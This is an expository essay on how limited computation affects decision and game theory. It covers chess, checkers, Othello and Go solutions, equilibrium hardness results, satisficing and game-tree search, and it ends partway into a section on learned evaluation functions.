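# Agents that can evaluate their utility only during play: limited computation in decision and game theory

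## Why a utility for every joint outcome cannot be worked out in advance

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options. Game theory covers cases where several agents choose and each one's result depends on what the others do. Theorists in both fields usually start from a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. On this account, a rational agent takes the option with the highest number, or the highest average number when chance plays a part.

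The account leaves out the work of calculating the utilities. As Halpern and Pass (2014) point out in *Algorithmic Rationality*, traditional game theorists assume that players lose nothing by computing, so their players may calculate for as long as they like. A chess player, however, may have only two hours on the clock. In chess, as in most games of realistic size, the rules determine what every outcome is worth to each player, but nobody can work out all of those values before having to move.

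### The basic terms

In game theory, a game has a set of players, each with a set of actions. A joint action, or action profile, consists of one action for each player. Each player's utility function assigns a number, the payoff, to every joint action. In rock–paper–scissors, two players have three actions each, so a table with nine cells, one for each joint action, describes the whole game. Each cell gives the winner 1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw. The payoff has to cover everything the player cares about. *Representations of Games*, part of artint.info's online textbook of artificial intelligence, lists fairness, altruism and the well-being of society among the things a payoff may include.

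A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest utility available, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no one gains by changing only their own. In rock–paper–scissors, if both players settle on an action, at least one will want to switch. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each action with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Some games have several equilibria, and finding them does not settle what to do. In an example from artint.info's *Reasoning with Imperfect Information*, two people want to spend the day together, but one prefers football and the other shopping. Both going to football is an equilibrium, and so is both going shopping.

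Where players move in turn, theorists draw the game as a tree, with a branch for each possible move and the payoffs at the ends. Backward induction is the method of solving such a tree from its last moves to its first. Suppose Andy proposes how to divide two identical items and Barb accepts or refuses, a refusal leaving both with nothing. Andy can propose to keep both items and pay Barb a small bribe, a deal worth 1.9 to him and 0.1 to her. He can also propose one item each, or offer her both. Start with Barb: whatever the proposal, she gets something by accepting and nothing by refusing, so she accepts. Andy, foreseeing this, compares 1.9, 1 and 0 and keeps both items. (There is another Nash equilibrium in which Barb is set to refuse the bribe and Andy therefore shares. Backward induction excludes it, since Barb would not want to carry out the refusal if it came to that.)

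The game tree has only six endings, but a table of complete strategies for the same game needs 24 cells. Andy has three strategies, one for each proposal he can make. Barb has eight, because each of her strategies must fix one of two answers to all three proposals. As games get larger, their strategy tables grow much faster than their trees.

### Knowing the rule without knowing the value

In every chess position, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, took this result from earlier game theory, where it follows from the absence of chance and from both players seeing the whole board. He added that no one had a practical method for telling which of the three holds for a general position. So a player can know all the rules of chess, which completely define what each move is worth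 under perfect play, and still be unable to tell whether the current position is won.

The chess player has every fact that bears on the answer and lacks only the calculation, unlike someone who doesn't know a hidden card or the next roll of a die. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a one-player game. The player is given a long odd number and asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Because arithmetic determines which answer is right, under the traditional theory the player should work it out and give it, however many digits the number has. For a long enough number, though, most people would presumably take the dollar.

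Shannon also estimated how much calculation perfect chess would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves on each side before someone resigns, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, variations. He thought this conservative, since a machine would have to calculate through to checkmate. At one variation per microsecond, he wrote, the first move would take over 10^90 years. His own figures give about 3 × 10^106 years, so 10^90 is a very loose lower bound.

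Many of those variations run through the same positions, so a program could save work by storing one value for each position. Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10^43 positions. At a microsecond each, evaluating them all would take about 3 × 10^29 years, and a computer a trillion times faster would still need about 300 quadrillion years. A program can also skip branches that could not affect the choice, but artint.info's *Solving Perfect Information Games* describes most real games as still too big for a full search. Shannon proposed a program that looks a few moves ahead and estimates the rest.

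A game with many positions can still have a value that is easy to work out. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can tell whether a position is lost by writing the number of matches in each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. Shannon gives a second example, a variant of chess in which either side may pass. White can force at least a draw from the starting position, and proving this does not require examining any variations. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position with no winning move. Shannon knew of no rule for ordinary chess as simple and exact as the one for Nim, and he doubted that there would ever be one.

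### What it costs to optimise for oneself and for everyone

With several players, one must also choose what to calculate. Selfish optimisation means choosing one's own action to maximise one's own utility, given the others' actual or expected actions. Cooperative optimisation means choosing the whole joint action to maximise a shared objective, such as the sum of everyone's utilities. Neither term describes motive, so a player whose utility includes other people's welfare still optimises selfishly when she varies only her own action.

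Suppose ten players have ten actions each, and evaluating one joint action takes one millisecond. A selfish player who knows what the other nine will do has to evaluate only ten joint actions, one for each of her own actions, which takes 10 milliseconds. A cooperative optimiser who evaluates every joint action has 10^10 to evaluate, which takes about 116 days. With n players and k actions each, the selfish player needs k evaluations and the cooperative optimiser needs k^n. Adding an eleventh player therefore leaves the selfish player's time unchanged but increases the cooperative optimiser's to more than three years.

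Private information widens the gap. Suppose each player learns something the others do not, and the group has to agree beforehand on what each will do in each case. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (2012) reports that the computation needed to list all such joint plans grows exponentially with both the number of players and the number of things each might learn. If each of the ten players might learn either of two things, there are 10^20 joint plans, and listing them at a millisecond each would take about three billion years.

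These figures assume that every possibility is evaluated, and a group that knows more about its problem can often manage with far fewer evaluations. The shared objective is often a sum of local payoffs, each depending on only a few players. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) describes how to exploit this with variable elimination, which removes one player at a time and records that player's best action for each combination of actions by the players it interacts with. The amount of computation then depends on how densely the players interact and no longer rises exponentially with their number. If the ten players stand in a line and each affects only the next, there are nine local tables of 100 entries, or 900 evaluations, and the time falls from 116 days to about a second. The full search is needed when the problem has no such structure or the group does not know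 about it.

Players who act separately may fail to reach an optimum even after it has been computed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that a central planner can treat a game with shared payoffs as a problem for one agent who picks joint actions. The optimal value stays the same. But when several joint actions are optimal, the planner's solution does not determine which one each player will aim for, and players who aim for different ones can produce a joint action that is not optimal.

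The selfish player's ten evaluations also rest on the generous assumption that she knows the other nine players' actions. If she has only probabilities for them, the value of each of her own actions is an average over up to 10^9 combinations of their actions, so comparing all ten of hers again takes up to 10^10 evaluations. To predict the others' actions by working out what is best for them, she also needs their utilities.

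Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013) studied a version of this difficulty in *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*. Their algorithms start with no payoffs and ask for them one joint action at a time. For two players with k actions each, they proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium can require querying all k² joint actions, even in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Approximate equilibria can take far fewer queries. With payoffs between 0 and 1, at most 2k − 1 queries are needed to find strategies from which neither player could gain more than one half by switching. For 1,000 actions each, that is 1,999 queries instead of a million. But a possible gain of half the payoff range is a weak guarantee, and closer approximations take more queries. Having the full table is not always enough either, since even an approximate equilibrium is hard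 to compute in general, as Strass (2026) notes in *Sequential Games with Perfect Information*.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and a hundred times

A game's payoff table can also become too large to write out when a few players repeat a very small game. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Halpern and Pass use the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

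| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and −3 rather than −5 if the other defects. A selfish optimiser therefore does not need to predict the other player's choice. Two selfish optimisers both defect, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each gets −3. A cooperative optimiser adds the two payoffs in each cell, which gives 6 for mutual cooperation, 0 if only one player defects and −6 for mutual defection, so it has both players cooperate.

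If the same two players meet for exactly 100 rounds and both know the number, both defect in the last round, because no round follows it and it is the same as the single game. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens earlier, cooperating in round 99 cannot improve what happens in round 100, and both defect in round 99 too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Neyman states in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium results in defection by both players in every round. The equilibrium strategies may differ, but only in what they prescribe after moves that never occur.

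Each player then scores −300. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move, so two such players cooperate throughout and score 300 each. This pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because either player could cooperate for 99 rounds, defect in the last and finish with 302. The incentive to gain those 2 extra points depends on both players knowing when the game ends. Tit for tat nevertheless did very well in political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs, and human subjects in experiments often cooperate too. Halpern and Pass find it hard to call such people irrational when they do so much better than players who always defect.

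The backward induction argument covers every strategy in the hundred-round game. A strategy specifies a move after each possible history. If strategies that always produce the same play are counted as one, only the other player's past moves matter. There is then one possible history before the first round, two before the second and four before the third, for a total of 2^100 − 1 over 100 rounds. Each strategy prescribes cooperation or defection for each history, so there are 2^(2^100 − 1) strategies. Three rounds already allow 128 strategies, and five allow about two billion. For a hundred rounds, the number of strategies has about 3.8 × 10^29 digits. Neyman observes that this is more than the number of letters in all the books in the world.

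No one could write out the payoff table for that game, but its solution fits in a paragraph because every round has the same payoffs and the argument for the last round carries over to the rest. Shannon found no such regularity in chess, though his count for it is far smaller than Neyman's. The difficulty is greatest when a game is large and its players know of no shortcut. Theorists disagree about what a player should do in that case, or what a theorist should model the player as doing. Some keep the perfect optimiser as the standard for judging what real players do. Others would have the player search part of the game and estimate the rest, or treat each further computation as a decision in its own right. Others change the game, either by limiting the strategies a player can carry out or by reducing players' payoffs for the computing they do.

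## The case for keeping the perfect optimiser as the standard

One reason to keep the perfect optimiser as the standard is that judging an approximation requires some idea of what it approximates. In 2015 a research group at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a program that plays a two-player form of poker called limit Texas hold 'em. Its strategy is not quite a Nash equilibrium, but the group calculated that an opponent who always made the perfect reply would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (one of the forced bets) per game. This figure would be meaningless without a definition of the perfect reply.

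Comparison with the ideal also reveals errors in approximations that work well. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a small version of chess, played on a five-by-five board, is a draw. Its analysis of perfect openings found positions that Stockfish, a strong chess program, misjudges.

Defenders add that good strategies can become common without anyone calculating the optimum, because players learn through practice or those with bad strategies drop out. Computers have also found perfect strategies for some games.

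### Zermelo's theorem

Shannon used the result that every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, which goes back to a 1913 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. According to MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*, Zermelo considered two-player games with strictly opposed interests, no chance and a finite number of positions. The paper was long available only in German, which may be one reason later writers have so often misreported it. Zermelo's argument had gaps, and the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig closed one of them in 1927.

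A modern proof labels positions. We first label every checkmate as lost for the player to move. We then label a position won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Stalemates get no label. We repeat this step until a round adds no new labels, which must happen because there are finitely many positions. In any position still without a label, the player to move cannot reach a position lost for the opponent but, unless the game is already over, can move to another position without a label. Neither player can force a win from there, so the position is a draw.

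Each round labels at least one position, so a forced win never takes more moves than there are positions. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^43 positions, far too many for any computer to label. The theorem therefore establishes that the starting position has a value, but not what that value is or which first move secures it.

### Savage's two proverbs

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, faced a similar difficulty in decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he described an agent who gives each possible state of the world a probability and each consequence a utility, and who takes the act with the highest expected utility. He summed up this approach with the proverb "look before you leap", meaning that the agent decides now what to do in every situation that may arise. He summed up the opposing approach, leaving later choices until later, with "you can cross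 that bridge when you come to it".

Savage built his theory on looking before leaping, but he didn't think anyone could do it in full. In a passage his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he wrote that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory except in what he called a small world. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that a world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap.

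Savage thus kept the ideal but applied it only to problems that were small enough. A chess player can sometimes do the same. Computers have worked out the value of every position with seven or fewer pieces, so near the end of a game a player with access to their tables can look up the result of perfect play. In the opening she knows the rules just as well but has no such table, so she has to reduce the problem to a size she can handle. Savage's theory does not tell her how to do this, and if she does it badly she may leave out something that decides the game.

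### Games that computers have solved

A game too large for one generation of computers to solve may be solvable by the next. Researchers distinguish three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position. A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves this value from the start of the game, and a strong solution gives the value of every position that can arise.

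Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, shows that a game's value can be known without knowing a strategy that achieves it. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) describes an ultra-weak solution for the 11×11 board. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra piece of one's own never does any harm. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could put a piece anywhere and then follow that strategy herself, playing another arbitrary move whenever it called for a cell she already held. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy, although the argument does not specify its moves.

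*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) weakly solved checkers by proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and the researchers worked on them from both ends. Working back from the end of the game, they calculated exact values for all positions with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, much as in the proof of Zermelo's theorem. These tables cover 3.9 × 10^13 positions. The tables for up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996 to compute, but when the team restarted the project in 2001, they recomputed them in a month. Other programs searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in the tables. Players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly.

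The tables cover only about one position in 13 million, and the forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions. That was enough because a player needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves to guarantee a draw, so the proof can skip the positions that follow other replies. The researchers had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings. They also used approximation to find the exact answer. Chinook, a program that had overtaken all human players by 1996, estimated how good each position was. The researchers first treated any sufficiently high estimate as a win and any sufficiently low one as a loss, and proved the result on that assumption. They then raised the threshold step by step until the proof no longer depended on estimates.

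The next popular game to be solved was Othello, which has an estimated 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reported that it too is a draw. He had a strong Othello program called Edax evaluate all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, giving each at least ten seconds. From these he picked 2,587 whose predicted values, if correct, would together prove the draw. Checking them meant searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, and all 2,587 predictions were correct. He chose those positions to make the proof short, so they are not a random sample of Edax's predictions, and deeper in the search he found signs of systematic errors in its estimates. He also considers his solution only just good enough to count as a weak solution, because in some positions his program still needs a great deal of computation to find its move.

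Go is much further from a solution. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found the values of boards with up to 30 points, whereas the full board has 361. They solved the 5×5 board in 16 minutes with six threads, while the previous best program took 5.25 hours with six processes. They also found that a detail of the rules can change a game's value, so a perfect optimiser needs the exact rules as well as unlimited time. On the 4×7 board, Black wins by all 28 points under the simpler rule, which bans only an immediate recapture that restores the previous position. If the rules ban recreating any earlier position of the whole board, Black wins by only 12, and the published line of perfect play fails.

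*Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) still lists chess as unsolved. The number of chess positions is roughly the square of the number for checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to stay unsolved for a long time unless some new technology appeared. Takizawa thinks chess might be the next big game to be solved, but says this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as more computing power.

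### What the hardness theorems prove

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. They usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that algorithms can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps may grow as fast as 2 raised to a fixed power of the input size. A problem in EXPTIME is EXPTIME-complete if a polynomial-time procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. Their version has an n by n board, more pieces as n grows and no fifty-move rule, and the problem is to decide whether a given player can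 force a win from a given position. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so generalised chess has none either.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's result describes how the work grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't establish how much work ordinary 8×8 chess takes. The 8×8 board has a fixed number of positions, and anyone with a complete table of their values could look up the answer for any of them. J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that n by n checkers is EXPTIME-complete, but Schaeffer and colleagues solved the 8×8 game in 2007. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein did rule out a quick rule, like the one for Nim, that works for every position on boards of every size. The reasons to think ordinary chess is out of reach are the number of positions and the lack of any known shortcut.

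Finding a Nash equilibrium can be hard even for someone who has the whole payoff table. Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists, so the difficulty lies only in finding it. Theorists place the problem in a class called PPAD, which is defined using a network of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. If a point has an arrow out but none in, a path starts there and must end somewhere, because the network is finite. A computer can quickly work out the arrows at any one point, but the network may be exponentially large, so following the path to its end may take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains the problems that a polynomial-time procedure can translate into finding such an end, and the PPAD-complete problems are the hardest among them.

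Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with several players, and in 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for two. With three or more players, the result has to be about approximate equilibria, because a three-player game may have only one equilibrium, with irrational probabilities that no one can write out in full (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025, *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*). For two players, approximation is still hard if the most a player may gain by switching must shrink polynomially as the number of actions grows. Polynomial-time algorithms exist if players may still gain about 0.34 of the payoff range by switching.

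The PPAD result is weaker in one respect than the one for generalised chess, because it depends on the assumption that PPAD-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, which most theorists believe but no one has proved. The result also doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, whose equilibria a computer can find in polynomial time from the payoff table. Chess is such a game, but it is still hard because its payoff table is too large to write down.

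### Asking only that nobody do their worst

If perfect play is too hard to compute, one might require less of the players. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) looked for joint actions in which no player makes a worst response. An action is a worst response if every other action would give the player strictly more, given what the others do. This requirement is very weak, because players with ten actions each could all meet it while playing their ninth best.

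In the model, each player has a fixed number of actions, m, and chooses one without randomising. A full payoff table would grow exponentially with the number of players, so the input is a set of logical circuits that calculate each player's payoff from the joint action. The first theorem is that deciding whether there is a joint action in which no player chooses a worst response is NP-complete, as it is for a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them.

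The proof starts from another NP-complete problem, whether any combination of true and false inputs makes a given logical circuit output "true". Ahunbay and colleagues turn the circuit into a game with a group of m players for each input. If each group agrees on true or false and these inputs make the circuit output "true", every player gets a large bonus and would lose it by switching. Otherwise, the members of each group get different payoffs, from 0 to m − 1, and the member who gets 0 would do better with any other action. Some player is therefore making a worst response unless the groups have agreed on inputs that make the circuit output "true".

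Ahunbay and colleagues next considered potential games, in which one function of the joint action changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. Each profitable switch raises the function, so players who keep making such switches must eventually reach an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially many switches. The second theorem is that finding a joint action without worst responses in these games is complete for PLS, the class of problems whose goal is a solution that no small change can improve. This holds even if all the players have the same payoffs.

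Finding a joint action without worst responses is easier when only some of the players must avoid theirs. If everyone picks one of ten actions at random, on average at least nine-tenths of them avoid their worst response, and a few more draws than there are players will probably produce a joint action in which at least nine-tenths do. The same method finds one in which a tenth of the players make a best response. Requiring larger fractions makes the search NP-hard. If each player's payoff depends on at most three neighbours and everyone has at least 28 actions, a joint action without any worst responses always exists, and a randomised algorithm finds it in polynomial time. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium without randomisation is still NP-complete.

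These theorems weaken the objection that intractability is due to the optimiser's perfection alone. The far weaker demand that every player avoid her worst response is just as intractable in general. A single player who knows the others' actions can avoid her worst response by comparing m payoffs, so the difficulty lies in satisfying all the players together.

### Whether the standard can still advise or predict

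Telling a player to make the best move doesn't help if the player can't find it, but defenders of the perfect optimiser can reply that someone else may do the calculation. Becker and colleagues study a case in which each citizen controls an equal share of a public budget. An adviser computes an equilibrium beforehand and tells the citizens how to divide their shares, and no citizen can do better by departing from the advice if the others follow it. They found polynomial-time algorithms for several common kinds of preferences, so an adviser could do the calculation in those cases. Precomputed tables likewise supply the best moves for chess endings, but no adviser can calculate the best move from the opening position.

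Even a complete solution to a game can be poor advice against a fallible opponent. If it lists only wins, losses and draws, it treats every drawing move in a drawn position as equally good. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that plays this board game and prefers the draws that are hardest for its opponent to hold. Once the program had steered the game towards one type of drawn ending, its opponent almost always made a mistake and lost. A defender could say that this program is the better optimiser, since it still secures at least a draw and responds to the opponent it faces. But to do so it needs an estimate of where that opponent will go wrong, which the rules of the game do not provide.

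The best-known defence of the ideal as a prediction comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) he argued that an expert billiard player shoots as if he had worked out the geometry, though he has not. Firms, he argued, likewise behave as if they maximised profits, because those that fall far short tend not to survive. Checkers offers some support for the claim that practised experts play as if they had done the calculation. Grandmasters had believed for decades that the game was a draw. When Schaeffer and colleagues proved this, they compared the main lines of their proof with human analysis and found only unimportant errors on the human side. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. Othello experts had also correctly predicted the result of their game.

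The hardness theorems also limit what players can learn through practice, however. If some learning process always took players to an equilibrium in a polynomial number of simple steps, a computer could imitate it and so solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time. Ahunbay and colleagues argue similarly that reaching a joint action without worst responses requires someone to solve an intractable problem, whether the players reason their way there, follow an analyst's recommendation, negotiate or learn. Ahunbay and colleagues conclude that any theory which predicts such outcomes for games in general fails a basic test of plausibility.

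The defenders' best answer is that these theorems concern the hardest games in each class, and people may mostly play easier ones. Ahunbay and colleagues leave open how hard typical cases are, and they suggest that simple learning might avoid worst responses much faster than it reaches an equilibrium. The evidence from checkers fits this answer but doesn't generalise far. Checkers experts spent years on one unchanging game, with opponents who punished their mistakes and a large literature to learn from. Someone who meets a large game for the first time has none of these advantages, so there is little reason to expect her to play as if she had solved it.

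## The case for searching part of the game and estimating the rest

A player who cannot solve a game can examine part of it and settle for a good move. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), suggested that people often handle complicated decisions in roughly this way. He saw no evidence that anyone in such cases carries out the calculations that the classical theory requires, and he wanted a definition of rational choice that fits the information and computing capacity people have. Designers of chess programs arrived at a similar method, starting from Shannon's proposal to look a few moves ahead and estimate the rest.

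### Taking the first option that is good enough

Simon began by simplifying the payoffs. His agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of giving each its own number. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Psychologists call this threshold the aspiration level. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. A year later, Simon named this "satisficing".

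A rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000 even if both prices are satisfactory, but Simon pointed out that offers for a house often arrive one after another, so she may have to accept or refuse $16,000 before she knows whether anyone will offer $25,000. In his account, the aspiration level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she does not, so an agent who keeps failing will usually end up with something she can accept. She can instead keep her standard and look for options she had not considered. If options differ in several respects, as jobs differ in salary, climate and prestige, she can set a level for each without weighing one against another.

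Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves, needs a minute to examine each, and will accept any move that wins at least a pawn. If the first two moves she examines fall short and the third wins a pawn, she plays the third after three minutes instead of 30, although one of the 27 moves she never examined may win a rook. If five of the 30 moves meet her standard and she takes them in random order, she will examine about five on average. If only one does, the average is 15.5, and if none does, she spends all 30 minutes and still has to lower her standard. How much time she saves depends on how common satisfactory moves are and on the order in which she examines them. Simon had no theory of that order, so his model often cannot predict which of several satisfactory moves a player will choose.

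Simon thought that chess players use a version of this procedure in the middle game and endgame. A player picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them refutes it. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 of the about 10^24 variations that eight moves by each side allow. This is a rough estimate from two positions, and the method works only if the player can recognise a fair share of the won positions as won. He allowed that a more general measure of how good a position is might suit the opening.

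### Looking a few moves ahead

Shannon gave an example of an evaluation function, which scores a chess position. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the opponent's total. It also takes off half a point for each pawn weakness and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, again relative to the opponent. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration and thought any chess principle probably has counterexamples.

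Depth-limited minimax applies an evaluation function to the positions a fixed number of moves ahead and then works backwards, as in backward induction. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the search stops there. The values below come from Dragan's Berkeley lecture *Search with Other Agents*, and higher values are better for White.

| White's move | Values after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
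|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 12, 8 | 3 |
| **B** | 2, 4, 6 | 2 |
| **C** | 14, 5, 2 | 2 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest value, so A is worth 3 and the other two moves are worth 2. White therefore plays A. Move C could lead to 14, but only if Black blunders. A deeper search takes the highest value on each of White's turns and the lowest on each of Black's. The program finds the best move in a shortened game whose payoffs are estimates. If the estimates were exact, it would need to look only one move ahead.

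Minimax uses only the order of the estimates, so an evaluation function for chess just has to rank positions correctly. In games with dice, the sizes of the estimates matter too, because the program has to average over the possible rolls. In an example with values from *Adversarial Search* (Weld, 2014), one option leads to 0 or 40 and another to 20 or 30, each with equal probability. The second option has the higher average, 25 against 20. Squaring the four values keeps their order but gives the first option the higher average, 800 against 650.

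Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move as minimax with less work. In the table, after computing that A is worth 3, the program turns to B and finds that Black's first reply gives 2. B can't be worth more than 2, so the program skips the other two replies. It has to examine all three replies to C, because the first two, worth 14 and 5, don't rule out that C is better than A. In total, it evaluates seven positions instead of nine. If it had examined C's reply worth 2 first, it could have skipped the other two and evaluated only five.

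The savings are much larger in deep searches. Weld considers a chess program that evaluates 10,000 positions a second for 100 seconds, or a million positions per move. With about 35 legal moves in each position, four single moves, two by each side, lead to 35^4, or 1.5 million, positions, so a full search reaches a depth of about four. A full search to depth eight would have to evaluate 2.25 × 10^12 positions, which would take over seven years. If the program always examined the best move first, alpha-beta would need to evaluate only about 3 million, which would take five minutes, so it could search about twice as deep in the same time. No program can always do this without already knowing the best moves, but it can come closer by first trying captures or the moves that a shallower search preferred.

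### Searching every move or only some

Shannon called a strategy that searches every line to the same depth "type A", and he expected it to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side lead to about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to evaluate at a microsecond each. He preferred a "type B" strategy, which follows checks, captures and other forcing moves further and ignores moves that look pointless. Human masters are very selective. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud, and in one case Shannon reports, the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all.

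A selective program may discard a move that looks bad but is very strong, such as one that leaves a piece open to a capture the opponent cannot safely make. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A, with some selectivity. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second and extended some lines to 40 single moves.

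For a time, then, a method based on human play lost out to one that no human could perform. Shannon had allowed for this, since he wanted a program's strategy to suit the computer's speed and accuracy rather than copy human thought. How people cope with limited computation is therefore weak evidence of how a machine should.

### The horizon effect

An evaluation can be badly wrong if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen takes Black's on the last move searched, White appears to be a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed continuing each line until the position is quiet, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves. Programmers now call this quiescence search.

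The horizon effect is harder to fix. Suppose Black's program searches four single moves ahead, and White can capture Black's trapped bishop on the fourth. If Black first offers a pawn that White has to take, White can't capture the bishop until after the fourth move. The program now counts a loss of one point instead of three, so it gives up the pawn. On the next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the program may give up another pawn. Black ends up losing the bishop and the pawns. Quiescence search may not help, because the positions where the search stops can be quiet. A deeper search would reveal this loss, but the program could make the same mistake with a loss just beyond the new limit.

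A short horizon can mislead a program even when no move is risky. Dragan describes a program that looks two moves ahead in Pacman, a video game in which the player scores by eating dots. If only one dot is within reach, eating it now and eating it on the next move give the same total, so the program may wait. Because it plans again after every move, it can put off eating indefinitely.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

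Around 1980 the computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found that in some models of games, searching deeper makes a program's conclusions less reliable. Nau called such games pathological. In Beal's model, every position is either won or lost and has the same number of available moves, and the evaluation function mislabels a fixed share of positions at random.

In a version with two moves per position and an error rate of 10%, both moves from a lost position lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A program that looks one move ahead recognises the loss only if it labels both of these correctly, which happens 81% of the time. It therefore misjudges 19% of lost positions, compared with about 7% of won positions. If the share of won positions is the same at every depth, which here means about 62%, the overall error rate rises to 12% after one move of search, 14% after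 two, 19% after four and 32% after eight. The program would make fewer errors if it evaluated the position directly, without searching.

The pathology comes from the assumption that the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated. Nau studied a game in which players take turns discarding half of a board of ones and zeros until the last square decides the winner. Deeper search led to worse moves when he filled the squares independently at random, but to better moves when he made positions close together in the game tree tend to have similar values. In *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (2010), Nau and colleagues found in simulations that pathology is also more likely if each position has many moves and if the evaluation function distinguishes only a few grades.

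Looking further ahead usually improves decisions in chess, partly because the positions that follow from a given one tend to have similar values. A player who is a rook ahead, for example, is usually still a rook ahead a few moves later. It also helps that chess evaluation functions distinguish many grades of position, and that a deeper search reaches more checkmates and decisive captures, where the estimates are more reliable. Weld's rule of thumb is that the deeper a program searches, the less the quality of its evaluation function matters. Even in chess, though, Nau and colleagues found positions in two kinds of endgame where looking further ahead made the decision worse.

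### Learned evaluation as computation done in advance

A program that learns its evaluation function from earlier searches uses computation done before the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes this method in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The program plays against itself and chooses each move with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the lines that look most promising. Its developers then train a neural network to predict, from the position alone, how often the search tried each move and who went on to win. The trained network approximates the result of a search in one quick calculation. Unlike the tables for checkers and chess endings, which give exact values for some positions, the network gives approximate values for any position.

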